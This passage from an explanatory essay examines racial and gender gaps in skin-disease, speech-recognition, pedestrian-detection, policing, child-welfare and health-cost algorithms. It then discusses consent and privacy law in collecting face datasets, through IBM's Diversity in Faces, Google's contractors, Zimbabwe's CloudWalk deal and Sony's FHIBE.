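One small experiment suggests that training on equal numbers of images may not make models equally accurate for lighter and darker skin. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* (2021) compared a model trained on images of lighter skin with one trained on the same number of images of darker skin. According to a later review, *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), the model for lighter skin was better at telling melanoma from another common skin cancer. Each set had only 150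 images, so this is weak evidence.

Missing diseases may matter more than missing skin tones. Public collections of skin images consist mostly of suspected cancers, while many patients in poorer countries have eczema, scabies or fungal infections. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on cancer images. Its balanced accuracy, which gives every diagnosis equal weight, fell from 0.62 on familiar conditions to 0.21 on unfamiliar ones. When they compared performance across skin tones on similar diagnoses, the gaps for four models were only 0.10 to 0.18, and the cancer model did worst on the lightest skin.

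The two effects are closer in size than they appear from these figures. The skin-tone test had two possible answers, so guessing would score 0.5. The cancer model's gap of 0.14 is therefore 28 percent of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, and its drop on unfamiliar diseases is about 49 percent by the same measure. But each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, so chance could account for much of the skin-tone gap.

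Recent results are better but still uneven. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, combined six studies and found an AUC of 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. The difference between specialist clinics (0.90) and smartphone use (0.81) was slightly larger.

*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) makes the most favorable recent claim, that its model reversed the usual gap between lighter and darker skin. Two other medical models did worst on type VI skin, the darkest type, scoring 28.1 and 9.8 percent. The test covered only the ten most common diseases in the Fitzpatrick 17k collection, whose diagnoses Daneshjou and colleagues consider unreliable because no biopsies confirmed them.

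### Speech recognition

African American English is a dialect with its own regular grammar and pronunciation. A speaker may say "she happy" for "she is happy," or shorten "test" to "tes'." Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, cite an estimate that the dialect makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in open text collections. Common quality filters also remove it more often than they remove mainstream American English. Text matters here because many speech systems include a language model trained on it. The dialect is also scarce in major collections of recordings.

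The best-known measurement of the resulting gap is Koenecke, Nam and colleagues' *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). They ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and compared the output with human transcripts. The word error rate is:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A speech recognition system's word error rate is the number of words it replaces, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. The average rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. If a transcript with an error rate above 50 percent is considered useless, 23 percent of the recordings of Black speakers produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6 percent for white speakers.

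The term "undersampled majority" fits speech recognition less neatly than face analysis. The transcription error rate was 41 percent for Black men, 30 percent for Black women, 21 percent for white men and 17 percent for white women. White women, whom Buolamwini includes in the undersampled majority, therefore had the most accurate transcripts.

To find the cause, the researchers compared 206 pairs of identical short phrases spoken by Black and white people. The error rates for Black speakers were still about twice as high on average, so vocabulary and grammar could not explain the gap. They concluded that the software had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm, probably because it had learned from too few recordings of Black speakers. They could not confirm this shortage because the companies' training recordings were not public. The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers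 from the East, so some of the gap could be regional.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer speech recognition systems on recordings of Americans reading the same sentences. All nine had their highest error rate on Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, at 8.45 percent, compared with 2.79 percent for white speakers. The difference of 5.7 points is much smaller than the 16 points in the earlier study, but the ratio is higher, at 3.0 instead of 1.8. The comparison between the studies is rough because reading aloud is easier to transcribe than conversation, and having everyone read the same sentences removes differences in dialect grammar.

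OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had error rates of 10.25 percent for Black speakers and 9.42 percent for white speakers, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the Qwen model would still be the better choice for Black speakers. On Indian-accented English, Whisper-large-v3 did worse than a version one-sixth its size because it often added words that nobody had said.

Bigger models have not reliably closed the performance gap between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025 on regional and second-language English accents. The gap between mainstream American English and the worst-served accent shrank significantly in only two of eight datasets. They also found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in developers' own reports used a dataset concerned with accents, so a developer could make a system much worse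 for these speakers without noticing.

Training speech recognition systems on more recordings of African American English does help. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using software to pick out such recordings and training a system further on them, which reduced the relative disparity by 38.9 percent. Mojarad and Tang found that larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of features such as the missing "is." Developers may therefore need to choose recordings that contain these features.

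Errors by speech systems can affect medical care. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) reports that all four speech systems tested on conversations between nurses and patients at home did significantly worse for Black patients. The largest differences were in emotional and social language, which nurses use to judge how a patient is coping.

### Pedestrian detection

A driver-assistance system that overlooks a pedestrian can kill someone. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), of Georgia Tech, studied BDD100K, a collection of street scenes from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Annotators could label skin tone only for people who appeared large in the images. The training images included 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned pedestrians, a ratio of about 3.5 to one.

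Darker-skinned people were therefore 22 percent of the labeled pedestrians. If they are 75 percent of the world's people, their representation ratio is 0.3. If the comparison is instead the clinical estimate that 17 percent of Americans have darker skin, the ratio is 1.3, so the collection does not undersample them by that measure. They still supply fewer training examples than lighter-skinned people, which can be a problem even when a sample matches the population.

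The researchers measured how well eight detectors drew a box around each person. They calculated the overlap by dividing the area shared by the software's box and the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. When a detection needed at least 75 percent overlap to count, average precision was 67.1 percent for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 percent for darker-skinned people. When 50 percent was enough, the figures were 92.0 and 91.4 percent. The detectors found both groups about equally well but placed the boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people, so the study is not good evidence that cars fail to detect them.

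The evidence for even the smaller claim is uncertain. The test images included only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians, and Wilson and colleagues calculated that confirming a five-point gap would take about 4,000, plus 12,000 lighter-skinned ones. The eight detectors were also trained on a different collection of photographs, so the 3.5-to-one ratio cannot explain their results. A detector trained on the street scenes had a smaller gap, scoring 59.8 percent for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 53.5 percent for darker-skinned ones. Giving darker-skinned people three times the weight in training raised the scores to 63.4 and 58.3 percent.

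Xinyue Li and colleagues later tested eight detectors on more than 8,000 images. The first version of their paper, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people about 7.5 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, and that the gap between children and adults was about 20 points. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), presents the gap for children as its main finding and also reports a bias against women at night, but its summary no longer reports a gap by skin tone.

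The later study used 3,513 skin-tone labels, exactly the number in the Georgia Tech training set, so the two studies probably share the same pedestrians, and the later one is not an independent check on skin tone. The evidence of danger is stronger for children, who are smaller and occupy fewer pixels, but the term "undersampled majority" does not cover age. Both studies tested research software on still pictures. Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, a laser sensor that measures shape and distance and does not rely on images of a person's skin.

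### Policing and child welfare records

Some groups are harmed because too much data is recorded about them. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crimes will happen, so that police can patrol there. But the records contain only crimes that somebody reported or an officer noticed, and officers notice more crime in the places they patrol most.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor of predictive policing software, to drug crime records from Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was about equally common among the city's racial groups, but police had recorded drug crimes mainly in a few poor and largely nonwhite neighborhoods. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

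New police records may not correct the bias in earlier ones. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other. If police send every patrol to the neighborhood with more recorded crimes, and each patrol records one more, the totals after 100 patrols are 160 and 40. That neighborhood's share of recorded crime has risen from 60 to 80 percent. If police instead divide patrols in proportion to the records, its expected share stays at 60 percent. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues proposed giving less weight to crimes that officers discover in places they patrol heavily.

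PredPol's defenders answered that police used the software to predict crimes such as burglary, which victims usually report, and not drug offenses. Two of its founders also helped run a randomized trial in Los Angeles, which found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when patrols followed the algorithm and days when they followed human analysts. This is reasonable evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it does not show that either was fair, because the analysts also relied on police records.

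Child welfare records cover some income groups more than others. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 when someone reports that a child may be neglected. The tool searches the county's records on the family and produces a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the county will place the child in foster care within two years. A call screener sees the score before deciding whether to recommend an investigation.

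In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks objected that the county knows far more about poor families than about richer ones. About a quarter of the tool's original variables directly measured poverty, such as the use of food assistance. The county has no such records of parents who pay for private therapy or drug treatment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 poor parents and 100 of 1,000 rich parents have been treated for addiction, and the county has records of 90 of the treated poor parents and 10 of the treated rich ones. Addiction will look nine times as common among the poor parents.

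The people missing from welfare data are the wealthy, and their absence protects them. Adding more records about poor families would make the imbalance worse. Adding the private medical records of the rich could reduce it, but only by extending the surveillance to everyone.

The tool's designers argued that call screeners could already look up much of this information but had little time to do so, and that the software would use it more consistently. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that if the county had followed the scores alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. When workers could disagree with the scores, the difference was 9 points. This supports keeping people in charge, but it does not show whether the tool made decisions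 more or less equal than they had been before.

### Health care costs as a substitute for need

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

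Less money is spent on care for Black patients than for equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have more trouble getting care. In this hospital the difference was about $1,800 a year. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrollment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

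A shortage of Black patients in the data can't explain this, because the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. More records would have made those predictions more precise without making them a better measure of illness. The researchers then trained new models on the same patients' data. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when a model predicted costs, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

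Cost is an understandable choice of target, since sick people cost more and every insurer has the figures. Recorded diagnoses are also imperfect, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The researchers therefore also compared results such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which again showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Working with the manufacturer, they found that a target combining health and cost reduced the bias by 84 percent.

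This is the same fault as label bias in hiring, where a program learns to predict managers' approval instead of good work.

### How an auditor can tell the faults apart

"Undersampled majority" describes people missing from data and institutions. It does not cover the excess of records on poor families in Allegheny County or the use of cost to measure illness, though both can harm women and people of color. An auditor can check for each of these three problems with a different comparison.

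| Possible fault | What to compare | Result that points to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people from a group | The group's error rate before and after training with more of its members | Its error rate falls |
| Too many records about a group | Official records and a source that does not depend on officials' attention, such as a survey | The records show a larger difference between groups than the other source does |
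| The wrong target | People from different groups who received the same score | One group has greater need, or does better work, at that score |

The target is the best thing to check first, because an error rate means little if the answers it is measured against are wrong. If an auditor had checked the hospital program only against costs, it would have looked accurate for everyone. A low representation ratio is only a reason to run the training test, because in the chest X-ray experiments, balancing the data by sex mattered for some models and hardly at all for others.

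One system can have several of these faults. Skin disease programs have been trained on data from few dark-skinned patients, and often on diagnoses by doctors who overlook cancer on dark skin. The Allegheny tool uses uneven records to predict foster care placement, which is a county decision, not a direct measure of harm to a child.

Every comparison in the table needs evidence from outside the system, such as biopsies, human transcripts, surveys or blood tests. Such evidence is scarce for child neglect. The Allegheny tool's designers have checked its scores against hospital records of injured children, but neglect often leaves no injury, so an auditor who relied on those records would miss many of the children the tool is supposed to find.

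## Collecting the missing data with consent

More data about a group can make software more accurate for its members. For face recognition, the people whom earlier datasets left out would have to supply pictures of their faces, and they may have good reasons to refuse. A woman whose phone fails to recognize her would benefit from better training data, but a police force could use software trained on the same pictures to identify her at a protest.

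In 2018 and 2019, IBM, a Chinese company and contractors working for Google all looked for pictures of more varied faces. None of these projects seems to have given the people in the pictures much control.

### IBM's Flickr photographs

Mojsilovic and Smith (2018) called the lack of diverse training data one of the biggest causes of bias in facial analysis. They were writing in June 2018, four months after the Gender Shades results appeared. In the same article, *IBM to release world's largest facial analytics dataset*, they promised a public collection of more than a million images. IBM released Diversity in Faces in January 2019.

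*Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset of about 970,000 images of faces, selected from a public collection of 100 million photographs that people had uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr. For each face, the dataset records measurements such as the distances between features, facial symmetry and skin color, along with estimates of age and sex.

Merler and colleagues offered the project's measurements as a first step, not as a direct correction of the shortage of women and darker-skinned people. They wrote that they could not build a balanced dataset until researchers had worked out how to measure balance, and they acknowledged that Flickr's users were a skewed group.

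In March 2019, NBC News told some of the photographers that IBM had used their pictures, and several were dismayed. Price explained in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019) that IBM would remove a picture if the photographer emailed a link to it, but the company had not revealed whose photographs it had taken. By then, Raicu wrote in *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*, about 250 organizations had requested access to the data. IBM said removing a picture would not affect copies it had already shared. The company defended the project as necessary for fairness and said only verified researchers could get the data.

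IBM had used pictures with Creative Commons licenses, which let other people reuse a work without paying. The photographer grants the license, and the person in the picture may not know about it. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) points out that these licenses cover only copyright and cannot replace informed consent. Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, found "wedding," "family" and "party" among the ten most common tags in a sample of the dataset, and guests at such events had agreed, at most, to be in a friend's photo album.

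Illinois residents began suing in 2020 under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of a person's face. The law allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional one. IBM argued that the law excludes photographs, but Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reported that the judge was not persuaded.

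The cases against IBM and FaceFirst, a face recognition company, ended by agreement. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* explains that Microsoft and Amazon won because their conduct had too little connection with Illinois and they had not used the dataset to improve their products. Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* reports that Google settled in October 2025 on undisclosed terms. So the courts never decided whether reducing bias could excuse collecting face data without consent.

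The dataset seems to have brought little benefit to set against this intrusion. According to GeekWire's *Amazon and Microsoft deny using Flickr pics for facial recognition*, both companies said they had tested the dataset and found that it would not make their software more accurate. They had a legal reason to say so, but the judges who accepted that they had not used it relied on employees' sworn testimony. Fabris and colleagues list only two fairness studies that used the dataset. By January 2020, IBM's download link led to a general page about trust in AI.

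### Face scans for gift cards

In 2019, Google's contractors asked people for permission to scan their faces in 3-D and offered them $5 gift cards in return. Google wanted the scans for the face recognition in its Pixel phones. That October, the New York Daily News published accounts from former workers. According to Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019), the workers said they had daily quotas and orders to give priority to people with dark skin.

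The workers said they were told to look for students and homeless people, who would be more likely to want the gift card. One said homeless people were chosen because they were "the least likely to say anything to the media" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color*, 2019). Others said they had misled people about the scans.

Google had hired the workers through Randstad, a staffing company. The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* quotes an email in which Google executives said they wanted a secure feature that "works across different skin tones and face shapes." One former worker said that no Google manager was present when Randstad ordered them to focus on Black homeless people in Atlanta, so it is unclear who was responsible. Google suspended the collection and investigated, but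 does not seem to have published its findings.

Most of these details come from anonymous workers. *City worker saw homeless people lined up to get $5 gift card* describes a photograph of homeless people lining up in an Atlanta park. The photograph supports the claim that the contractors scanned homeless people, but it can't show what the contractors told them.

Google's aim was reasonable, because a phone that confuses dark-skinned faces could unlock for the wrong person. But people can't give informed consent if the person asking has misled them, and $5 is harder for a homeless person to turn down. If the accounts are accurate, Google would have improved the representation of dark-skinned people in its data by having contractors seek out those least able to complain.

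### The Zimbabwe deal

In 2018, Zimbabwe's government agreed to set up a national face recognition program with CloudWalk, a company in Guangzhou, China. Under the reported terms, Zimbabwe would send CloudWalk pictures of its citizens, which the company would use to make its software more accurate on dark skin. CloudWalk could then have sold the improved software across Africa.

The government made this agreement for its citizens, and people who need an identity card can hardly refuse to be photographed for one. Better software would also have helped a government with a record of suppressing protest identify its opponents. It is unclear how far the plan went or how many pictures Zimbabwe sent, if any. In 2020, the United States restricted exports to CloudWalk over its alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in China.

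### Sony's consented benchmark

Sony AI, Sony's research division, set out to show that developers could collect images of varied faces with consent. After three years of work, it published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Nature* in November 2025. The benchmark has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Nature's press release.

Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, describe how Sony vetted ten data suppliers and hired four to recruit adults to send in photographs of themselves. The suppliers had to pay participants at least the local minimum wage and warn them that strangers might misuse their pictures, for instance to make deepfakes. Participants signed a consent form and reported their own ancestry, skin tone and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph.

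Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony then removes their pictures, publishes a new version of the dataset and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, telling them to delete it. This is a much stronger right than IBM offered, because Sony knows who has copies. It still depends on those users deleting their copies, and a withdrawal does not undo research or software that others have already derived from the pictures.

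The Sony team used the benchmark to test existing models. *FHIBE*, the team's own paper, reports that models tended to work better on younger and lighter-skinned people, although results varied by task. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, misgendered people based on their hairstyles. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, disproportionately linked people of African ancestry with rural settings and gave toxic answers that associated them with crime. An accuracy test that only checked whether a model had found a face would have missed these associations.

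FHIBE is small for such detailed comparisons. Sony aimed for equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, or about 40 people per group. If software failed on four people out of 40, its true failure rate for that group could be between about 3 and 24 percent. The actual groups are also uneven, with too many younger people and too few older ones.

Meta's Casual Conversations v2, released in 2023, is another dataset of paid volunteers who gave consent. It has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people from seven countries. With about 800 people per country, compared with about 24 in FHIBE, it is better for comparing those seven countries but leaves out most of the world. Unlike FHIBE's photographs, its videos can also be used to test systems that process speech.

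### The cost and limits of asking

FHIBE's images cost about $308,500 to collect, or $30 each. Quality checks, legal advice and a data platform added about $450,000. Neither figure includes the work of 25 Sony researchers, engineers and managers. At that rate, collecting a million images, roughly as many as in Diversity in Faces, would cost $30 million, which few universities could afford but a large technology company could.

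Sony does not allow developers to train ordinary models on FHIBE, so they can use it to detect undersampling in training data but not to correct it. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who led the project, hoped that others would find ways to collect consented data on a larger scale and to train good models on less of it.

Asking for consent also affects who is in the data. Sony excluded children because protecting their privacy and rights is difficult, although Xiang said that including them would have made the dataset more useful. Participants had to pass a short English test, which excluded the many people who don't know enough English. Sony also excluded residents of mainland China, about a sixth of the world's people, and residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, who together make up more than a quarter of Americans.

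Legal risk is probably why the four states were excluded. If a company negligently broke the Illinois law once for each of 10,000 residents, it could owe $10 million, about 13 times what Sony reported spending on FHIBE. A law that protects people's facial data can therefore give a careful developer a reason to leave those people out of a dataset.

### Representative data and privacy law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to use data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative," with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used. A hiring program for Portugal, for example, needs to work for the groups who apply for jobs there, even if its data don't reflect the world's mix of people.

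To check this, a developer may need to know applicants' ethnicity or disabilities. The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, normally forbids companies from processing such information without explicit consent or another specific justification. The same rule applies to biometric data used to identify people.

The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, keep it from other organizations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions suit a company checking its own product, but they would not allow it to publish the data as a benchmark for outsiders. Anyone who wants to publish such a benchmark therefore still needs consent.

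Amendments in 2026 extended the permission to use sensitive data against bias to systems that aren't high-risk. They also postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and the high-risk rules for AI built into certain regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies therefore have the wider permission well before they have to meet the requirement for representative data.

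The Illinois law has no similar exception for correcting bias, so a company that wants to test its face recognition software on Illinois residents needs their consent.

### Whether inclusion is a benefit

One argument for collecting more data is that developers owe it to everyone their systems will be used on. If a hospital uses a program to look for skin cancer, patients with dark skin are better off if the program was trained on pictures of skin like theirs. Leaving those pictures out would not stop the hospital from using the program on these patients. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) adds that some developers have responded to the lack of ethically collected data by not checking for bias at all, which leaves the errors in place.

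This argument is strongest when people want the system to work. A patient wants an accurate diagnosis, but a protester may not want the police to know her name. Suppose police scan a crowd of 1,000 protesters, and their software correctly identifies 600 and misidentifies 20. After training on more varied faces, it correctly identifies 900 and misidentifies five. Fifteen fewer people face a false accusation, but the police identify 300 more protesters. Someone who thinks the police should not scan the crowd at all would consider most of that improvement harmful.

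Discussing IBM's dataset, Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, warned that people were unknowingly helping to train systems that others might use against them (Biometric Update, *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets*).

AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell called for "consent, credit, and compensation" for people whose data developers use at a Harvard conference in April 2025. She also warned that "it's not always the case that having diverse systems is better." According to Harvard Magazine's *Taking the Fight for Equality into the AI Era*, she said companies might take data from underrepresented groups without consent in the name of diversity. Marginalized people, especially in poorer countries, might prefer to withhold their data from systems that could be used to oppress them.

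Refusing consent gives an individual only limited protection. One person's pictures make almost no difference to a model trained on millions, so the finished system could still be used on her. If many people in her group refuse, the software may work less well on them, and police who use it anyway could make more false matches among them. Buolamwini told Congress in June 2019 that people can hardly opt out of AI, because a neighbor may install a face recognition camera or a bystander may post their picture online.

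Buolamwini warns that accurate systems can be abused, so although accuracy across groups matters, the decision whether to build a system comes first. She also told Design Matters that travelers in American airports can decline a face scan, but most don't know this because staff just tell them to step up to the camera.

In Zimbabwe, more accurate software could have strengthened a surveillance program that citizens had not chosen, so it would have helped to ask whether to build the system before asking how to improve it. This approach is harder to apply to data with many possible uses, because a face scan collected for unlocking phones could also help train a police system.

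Sony tried to solve this problem by restricting how people may use FHIBE. Its terms forbid using the pictures to evaluate tools for law enforcement, or for certain high-risk uses in areas such as work and immigration. They also rule out tools that sort people into biometric categories, which seems to prevent a repeat of Gender Shades. The restrictions keep participants from helping to improve systems they might oppose, but also stop auditors from using the pictures to check some of the systems whose mistakes can do the most harm.
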